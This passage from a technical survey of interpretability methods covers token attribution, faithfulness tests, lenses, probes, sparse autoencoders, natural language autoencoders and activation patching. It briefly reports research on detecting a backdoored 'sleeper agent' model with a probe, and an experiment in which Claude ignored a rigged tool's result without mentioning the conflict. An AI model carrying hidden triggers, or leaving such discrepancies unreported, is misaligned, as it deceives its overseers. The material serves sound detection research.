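The team scores the fixed answer with the full prompt, then removes or replaces one token and scores the same answer again. They restore that token before testing the next one. A 1,000-token prompt takes 1,001 runs and about a million input tokens. A drop in the score isn't evidence that a token mattered if it is smaller than the normal variation between identical requests.

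Deleting tokens one at a time gives misleading scores when tokens are redundant. Suppose an email mentions "overdue" in the subject line and again in the text, and either mention is enough for the model to label it as a reminder. Deleting either mention alone doesn't change the label, so both get a score of 0. The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause the same problem for tests that disable one head at a time.

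Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by measuring each token's effect in every possible combination of the others. For a set N of n tokens, the value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

This equals the average increase in f from adding the token, over all the orders in which the tokens could be added to an empty prompt. In the email example, whichever mention is added first raises f from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each mention comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets a score of one half.

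The opposite case, where the model needs both tokens, also gives one half each, because now the credit always goes to the token that arrives last. Shapley values thus can't distinguish two tokens that are each sufficient from two that are both necessary. The following table compares the methods in both cases, with the output written as a + b − ab when either token suffices and as ab when both are needed:

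| Method | Either token suffices | Both tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, one at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Deletion of both together | 1 | 1 |

The deletion results separate the two cases if the team also deletes both tokens together. It is hard to know which pairs to try, since a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 of them.

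Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for long prompts, because n tokens have 2ⁿ subsets. For 1,000 tokens, that number has 302 digits. The usual solution is to sample random orders, add the tokens one at a time in each order, and average the increase from each token. Each order takes about 1,000 model runs, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. Scoring sentences instead of tokens takes far fewer runs, because a prompt of 20 sentences has only about a million subsets.

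*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values quickly, but for a simpler predictor that stands in for the language model. The predictor stores an embedding of the text before each token in a source document. For a given token in the model's answer, it looks up the most similar passages and predicts the next token from the tokens that follow them. The Shapley values measure each document token's effect on this prediction. Under the formula, a document token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. The method can therefore find where in a document the year "1997" came from, but it can't credit a "not" that reversed the model's conclusion. The paper reports accuracy 11–23% higher than earlier methods on two benchmarks, which is evidence that TokenShapley helps users find sources, but the method doesn't show what caused the language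 model's answer.

### Relevance propagation, costs and software

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output score to the prompt tokens, dividing the score at each layer among that layer's inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. Its rules are designed to keep the total constant across layers and to replace the plain gradient where it is unreliable. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), a similar method by Jantsch and colleagues, records the activations in a forward pass and holds them fixed, which makes the network approximately linear. It then sends the answer token's unembedding vector backwards through the network. By default, LTP splits the credit equally between the content that moves through the network, such as value vectors, and the signals that control where that content goes, such as queries and keys.

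The number of passes for one output and a 1,000-token prompt varies enormously:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Deletion, one token at a time | 1,001 | 0 |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | About 100,000 | 0 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0 |

Backward passes also take a lot of memory, because the software has to keep the activations from the forward pass. Activation patching needs a separate run for every item it scores, so it is much slower than LTP on long prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues timed LTP at 5 seconds and patching at 15 seconds on a set of short factual prompts. On a set with longer passages, LTP took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371. The same kind of calculation can also estimate the effects of a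 model's internal components.

Most of these methods are available in Inseq, an open-source Python library for Hugging Face Transformers models. The 2024 release described by Sarti and colleagues includes gradient times input, integrated gradients and several variants, deletion, ReAGent and attention weights. Much of it builds on Captum, a general attribution library. Users can target the contrast between two answers and save the scores with a record of how they were produced. Inseq can also analyse models compressed to 4 or 8 bits per weight, which reduces the memory needed to run large models. The scores then describe the compressed copy, so it is worth checking that its log-probabilities are close to those of the full model.

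### Attribution over generated reasoning

If a model writes "20 June is after 2 June, so the payment is overdue" before answering "Yes", a team can delete a date from the prompt but keep this reasoning. "Yes" then stays almost certain, so the date seems irrelevant. Letting the model write new reasoning after each deletion captures the date's full effect, but it requires many samples per deletion because the reasoning varies from run to run.

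Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a cheaper method, called CAGE, that follows influence through the generated text. They use an existing attribution method to score how much each generated token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. With these numbers in a matrix A, the total influence along all paths is

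Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms, because a token can only influence later ones.

In the invoice example, suppose the reasoning sentence depends on the due date and today's date with weight 0.5 each. The answer "Yes" depends on the reasoning sentence with weight 0.9 and directly on today's date with weight 0.1. A method that counts only direct influence gives the due date 0 and today's date 0.1. CAGE gives the due date 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and today's date 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55.

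Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring whole sentences to save computation. They combined it with five attribution methods and compared each combination with the method's direct-influence version. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." at several points in maths problems and checked whether the scores were spread over the original sentences. They counted a sentence as covered if its share of the score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE covered more sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. With sentence deletion on Llama 3 8B, for example, coverage rose from 26% to 44%.

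Even the best combination covered only 64% of the sentences, and real prompts contain distractions that are much harder to spot than "Unrelated sentence." The measure also assumes that the model relied about equally on every original sentence, which nobody checked.

In a second test, Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the maths problems. The comparisons aren't independent, because they use two related measures on the same prompts, but the consistency is good evidence that indirect influence matters.

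CAGE's simplifications discard information. Setting negative scores to zero removes any sentence that counted against the answer. The rescaling makes the scores for each generated token sum to 1, even if that token hardly depended on the earlier text. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a picture of the model's internal computation. CAGE also requires the full reasoning text, which many commercial services hide.

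### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Scores are faithful if they match what actually drives the model's output, and plausible if they match what a person would expect. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) reports that its method far outperforms integrated gradients and a Shapley-based method at identifying important words in text classification. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the reference lists of important words after reading each text and its label. Human annotators produced similar lists, so the test measures plausibility quite well. But if a classifier had learned to flag fake news by a celebrity's name, a method that correctly revealed this could score worse than one that highlighted words a person would expect.

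A basic test of faithfulness is to replace the model's weights with random ones. The scores should change a lot, because the model has lost everything it learned. According to Bau Lab's notes, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that simple gradients and integrated gradients pass this test on image models, while some popular methods fail. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on what the model learned.

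In a deletion test, a team removes the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether the output changes a lot (comprehensiveness), or keeps only those tokens and checks whether it stays the same (sufficiency). Repeating this for different numbers of tokens gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the result. The team also needs to run the test with random scores for comparison, because removing enough of any prompt will change the answer.

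Like the scores, these tests depend on how they remove tokens. Walker and Ewetz's sentence-deletion method and the test they use to evaluate it both replace sentences with end-of-text tokens. On the maths problems with Llama 3 8B, the method did much better than integrated gradients (0.285 against 0.429, where lower is better), but part of that lead may come from the method and the test removing text in the same way.

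A softer version of the test keeps each token at random with a probability equal to its score, by setting the embeddings of the other tokens to zero. If D is the distance between the model's original output distribution and the one after this masking, and D₀ is the distance when every token is masked, then

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this measure favours methods with high average scores. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that scores everything highly keeps more of the text and has an easier test. Their results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make the problem obvious:

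| Method | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores outperformed every established method in this comparison because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods and ten times as many as value zeroing.

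To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average a fixed target π. For example, taking the square roots (α = ½) of 0.81 and 0.25 gives 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average from 0.53 to 0.7. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Repeating the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve for each method.

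### How the methods compare

Huang and Chan used the corrected test to compare eight methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three classification datasets and two open-ended text datasets. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average on both models, but no method was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models, but three established methods did worse than random scores on one model and two did worse on the other. They also report that the methods beat random scores only when the target π is above one half. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs more context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

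Grad-ELLM's lead in average comprehensiveness on one of the two models also depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, whose scores are several times larger than those for the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth.

Jantsch and colleagues compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using factual statements (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb). They set the embeddings of selected tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token. Their total is the area under the curve when only the top tokens remain, minus the area when the top tokens are gone, so higher is better:

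| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention averaged over layers and heads | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Gradient times input takes little compute, but that is not much of an advantage here because it was hardly better than random on two of the three datasets. Attention weights did well, which is surprising given their poor reputation. Bau Lab's notes cite work from 2019 showing that attention weights often disagree with gradient-based scores, and that very different attention patterns can produce the same output. Both findings can be true, because attention weights may show which tokens the model used without showing how it used them, and these tests measure only the first.

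LTP had the highest total on all three datasets, and Jantsch and colleagues found the same ordering on other models. But as with Grad-ELLM, the people who ran the comparison had designed the winning method. They also left out token-by-token deletion, the obvious baseline. Integrated gradients may also have been at a disadvantage in some of these studies, since Huang and Chan used 16 steps and Walker and Ewetz used 20, while Bau Lab's notes suggest 50 to 300 passes.

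The comparisons show that a team should rely on a method only after it beats random scores on the team's own model and prompts. They don't support using one method for every task.

### Impossibility results and testable questions

Even methods that do well on benchmarks cannot reliably answer some questions about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, using these scores can be no better than random guessing for determining whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature.

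Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give an input the same score in two models even when a small change to that input moves their outputs in opposite directions. For example, let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so both methods give the input a score of 1. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

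Attribution can still be useful for narrow questions that a further experiment can settle. Bilodeau and co-authors argue that once a question is concrete enough, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods. To find out whether the model would still answer "Yes" on 20 May, the team can change the date and rerun the model. When the prompt is too long to test every change, attribution can produce a shortlist of tokens to edit. Editing a few randomly chosen tokens as well shows whether the shortlist was better than chance.

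In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a small model answered a question about Hawaii using retrieved Wikipedia passages. The scores suggested that part of the answer didn't depend on the passages, so the model might have memorised it. When the researchers removed the passages and asked again, the model still answered correctly.

Shilpika and colleagues followed up a negative score in a similar way. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the relevant text under the label "Passage", asked when NASA launched the Cassini probe, and got a muddled reply. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement would have turned the word into "Passentence". With either "Sentence" or "Passentence" as the label, the model clearly answered 1997. The score helped them find a token worth changing, but a negative score means only that an average replacement would have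 made the original, muddled reply more likely. They had to run the edited prompt to learn that the answer would improve.

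## Reading internal activations with lenses, probes and learned features

Token attribution connects the prompt to the output but doesn't show the steps in between. With read access to the activations, a team can also examine what the model has computed at a particular layer and position. An activation in a mid-sized model is a list of about 4,000 numbers, so the team has to translate it into something readable. Depending on the method, the result is a ranking of likely words, a yes-or-no answer about a property, a handful of concepts or a few paragraphs of English.

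### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the residual stream h after an earlier layer and applies the model's output step to it straight away, with W_U as the unembedding matrix:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The result is a next-token prediction that skips the remaining layers. In the sentence about Mary and John, a team could apply the lens at the last position after each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and find the first layer where "Mary" scores higher than "John". The method needs no training, and each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

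The logit lens works only if the layer already stores information in the form that the output step expects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the lens assumes the same coordinates in every layer and that its results in earlier layers are often uninterpretable. The lens always ranks some word first, even if the activation has nothing to do with upcoming words. A nonsense word at layer 3 therefore doesn't show that the model has no relevant information there. The tuned lens, a common variant, learns a separate correction for each layer.

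### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures how later layers transform an activation. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t alters the final residual stream at that position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for how strongly each number at layer ℓ affects each number in the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

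J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

The Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens if J_ℓ left every vector unchanged. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output step scores "France" by taking the dot product with (0, 1). A middle layer stores the concept as (1, 0), and later layers move the first number into the second place. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "France" a score of 0, because the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0. The Jacobian lens first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so it gives a score of 1.

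Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one context. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's overview of the field, gives the example of a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, where the concept "enemy" makes the word "France" more likely. That link mostly disappears when averaged over a thousand varied prompts.

The average also covers later positions, so the lens can detect words the model might use further on. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lens's list switched to the predicted next token.

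Computing J_ℓ takes much more work than applying the logit lens, but it only has to be done once per model. One backward pass gives one row of J_ℓ for every layer, so a residual stream of 4,000 numbers requires about 4,000 backward passes per prompt. *JLence*, an unreviewed personal reproduction, computed J_ℓ on a 64 GB Apple laptop for four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform for exploring model internals, offers ready-made readings for some open models.

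In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens still gives mostly noise. Its basic form can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many important ones. If a concept makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, those effects may also cancel out in the average.

### Linear probes

Lenses return whatever words score highest, so they are a clumsy way to answer a specific question, such as whether an activation distinguishes overdue invoices from others. A linear probe answers it with a small classifier:

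p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w has one weight for each number in the activation h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the invoice is overdue. The team collects labeled texts, runs each one through the model and saves the activation at a chosen layer and position. It then fits w and b so that p is close to 1 for overdue invoices and close to 0 for the rest. A simpler version sets w to the average activation for overdue invoices minus the average for the others. The method requires one forward pass per text and a quick calculation on an ordinary computer.

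Accuracy on the training texts means very little. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The team therefore needs to test the probe on texts not used for fitting, including some from a different setting. Suppose most of the overdue invoices in the collection contain the word "reminder". The probe may learn to detect that word, and a random split into training and test texts won't reveal the mistake because both sets have the same pattern. Overdue invoices without the word, or from another supplier, would reveal it.

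Barez and colleagues describe a probe that transferred surprisingly well. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. They built the probe from generic pairs in which the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was followed by "yes" or "no", with no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probe identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the activations for triggered and normal cases were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The result is therefore weak evidence that a similar probe would detect bad behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

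### Checking a probe with random labels

A probe may succeed because it is good at learning labels, and not because the model represents the property. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. The team trains the same kind of probe on random labels and compares the results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The random labels have to be learnable for this to be a serious test. For example, each word can get one random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe that memorises words will also do well on new sentences. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

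| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 61% | 33 points |
| Small neural network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The neural-network probe is more accurate, but it learns random labels almost as well, so its 97% accuracy is weak evidence about the language model. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with one trained on activations from a network with random weights. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, with a complex enough mapping, even a randomly initialised network can appear to implement an algorithm the researcher has chosen.

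A low score is also inconclusive, because the model may store the property in a form that the probe can't read.

### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires choosing the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels. It relies on the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Astral Codex Ten illustrates how this saves space with an example of three neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 together could mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

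An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation h into a longer list z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_in · h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out · z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_out is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so most entries of z end up at zero. Training also fixes the length of each column of W_out at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer, without using fewer features.

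The penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with strength a. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the best value is z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, z is 0.9, although 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z.

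Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a top-k SAE on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Each activation had 768 numbers, and the SAE had 6,144 features, of which 8 could be active for any token. To work out what a feature means, a person or a language model has to read the texts that activate it most. One feature in this SAE responded to sports statistics.

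This SAE has about 9.4 million weights. An SAE for activations of 4,096 numbers, with eight times as many features, has about 270 million weights for a single layer. Training also requires activations from a large body of text. Teams that use common open models can often skip training because researchers have published SAEs for the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models.

SAEs fail in several ways. According to Barez and colleagues, 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE are "dead", meaning they almost never activate. Several features may represent the same concept. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a "sport" feature might stay at zero for tennis because a "tennis" feature already covers it, so a zero doesn't show that sport is absent.

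The names people give features are also often too neat. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. When Kerrigan and colleagues asked five PhD students to try their tool, some found features they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own test sentences.

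The reconstruction is never exact, and the missing part may contain the information the team needs. To see how much is missing, the team can replace h with ĥ during a forward pass and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Good overall scores don't prove that the features reflect something the model has learned, so it is useful to compare the SAE with a second one trained on a version of the model with random weights.

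By 2025, researchers had begun to doubt that SAEs were better than simpler tools for practical work. A blogger's summary in Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures, reports that SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods on tasks such as lie detection. Barez and colleagues similarly consider linear probes a more direct tool when the concept is already known. They cite SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark in which better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. It makes sense that probes would work better for known concepts, because a probe learns from labels for exactly the property of interest and can use the whole activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

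### The dispute over readable neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a feed-forward layer after the nonlinear function. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together.

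On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire challenged this view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In passages that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he estimates from "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, with details to follow in a companion paper.

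Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and gradually takes on related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on seemingly random characters in web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain "pr" words. He also thinks that a famous neuron in an image model, which responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, actually detects V shapes.

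His 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase, but better tools and a looser standard for "one main meaning" could each explain part of it. The 90% figure is for a different model, Qwen3-32B, and thezvi warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like jump.

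Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In the Hindustan Times article, he worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to something harmful in combination with others.

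Part of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of several groups and describes each group separately. By that method, "diy" and "do it yourself" could count as two meanings, whereas Cammarata sees one function with an offshoot. A fairer test would be to write a description of each neuron, have someone else use it to predict the neuron's activation on new texts, and compare those predictions with ones made from randomly assigned descriptions. The texts should include some that activate the neuron only weakly, because the strongest examples tend to make any neuron's meaning look clear.

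Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that neurons are a useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that the neurons in feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs. If this holds widely, researchers could trace a model's behaviour through its own neurons and avoid the reconstruction error of an SAE. But sparsity means that few neurons are involved, and a person may still not understand what each one does. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and others can't check how he judged the neurons in Qwen3-32B until the companion paper appears.

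### Natural language autoencoders

Someone has to work out what an SAE feature or neuron means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and predicts the activation from the description alone. A description is good if the predicted vector is close to the original.

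Both models first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructor then trains by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

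FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Training on the summaries gave about 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8. Even the best of them therefore lost about a fifth of the variance.

A high FVE could also come from a private code between the two models, hidden in the choice or order of words. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. They also used five tests in which they knew what the activation should contain. Results improved during training on three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose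 from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that NLAs improve with training but don't show that they are better than other methods.

NLA descriptions also contain false statements about the text, at a rate Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call substantial, and further training didn't reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the description included a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more likely to be true if they were about the general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

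These results come from statements that the researchers could check against the input, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a generally reliable but imperfect judge. Nobody can check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe has far less capacity to do.

NLAs need by far the most compute of these methods. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours) and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, so users have to choose which tokens to examine. Anthropic has used NLAs to generate hypotheses in safety audits of its models, and Neuronpedia offers trained NLAs for some open models.

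### A readable number that did not decide the answer

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a correct reading can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user told the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

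The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output. They found an active feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result, but an "ends in 91" feature from the earlier calculation had a stronger influence on the reply. Someone who looked only at the activations on the tool's result could correctly read "92" there but wrongly predict that the model would answer 492.

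Control tasks don't protect against this mistake, because the information really is in the activation. For a property found by a linear probe, one further test is to remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This method, called amnesic probing, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 0), subtracting h's component along w leaves (0, 1), and the probe can no longer distinguish one input from another. A clear drop in the model's performance is evidence that it was using the property, provided the subtraction didn't also damage other information. If performance doesn't change, the model may not use the property, or it may have a second copy elsewhere.

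## Finding causes by swapping activations

Activation patching overwrites an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where the difference between the prompts affects the answer. Unlike amnesic probing, patching doesn't require finding a property in an activation first.

### One swap, step by step

The Mary and John example needs only two prompts and three forward passes. The metric is again the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the numbers are invented.

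1. Run the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save (cache) its activations. The logit difference is 3.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt, which has "Mary" in place of the second "John". The logit difference is −1, so the model now prefers "John".
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value, for example the residual stream at the second name after layer 6. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The logit difference is 2.

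The usual score is the share of the gap that the swap closes:

recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Recovery can also be negative or greater than 1. A recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean the activation holds three quarters of the information. Recoveries from different places don't have to add up to 1, because the same information can pass through several places in turn.

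The two prompts need the same number of tokens. If the replacement name took two tokens instead of one, every later token would shift by one position, and the experimenter would copy activations onto the wrong tokens.

With many prompt pairs, averaging the logit differences before dividing is safer than averaging each pair's recovery. A pair with a clean value of 0.2 and a counterfactual value of 0.1 has a gap of only 0.1, so a small shift of 0.3 would count as a recovery of 3 and could dominate an average of per-pair recoveries.

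### From one swap to a map

The clean sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a full map of the residual stream takes 168 patched runs. Part of it might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Position | Embedding | After layer 3 | After layer 6 | After layer 9 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words before the second name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second name | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 |
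| "gave a drink" | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Final "to" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1 |

Some of these values are known in advance, so they are a good test of the software. The first row has to be 0 because the two prompts are identical up to the second name and activations don't depend on later tokens. Restoring the embedding of the second name has to give 1 because that embedding is the only difference between the prompts. After the last layer, only the final position affects the prediction, so restoring any other position there has to give 0.

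The most informative part of the map is the middle, where the relevant information moves from the second name to the final "to", mostly between layers 6 and 9. The attention heads in those layers are therefore the next thing to test. Patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed at that position so far, while patching one head's output replaces only what that head adds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller parts later. The last step is path patching, which restricts the change to a single connection between two parts.

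To explore which parts of a model matter for a task, an experimenter swaps the activations of one part at a time between very similar prompts. To confirm that a set of parts does the task, the experimenter uses more varied prompts, corrupts the activations of everything outside the set, and checks whether the model still gives the right answer.

Testing each layer at each token position would take 80,000 runs per prompt pair for an 80-layer model and a 1,000-token prompt, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first.

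### The original noise-based method

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made causal tracing well known with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

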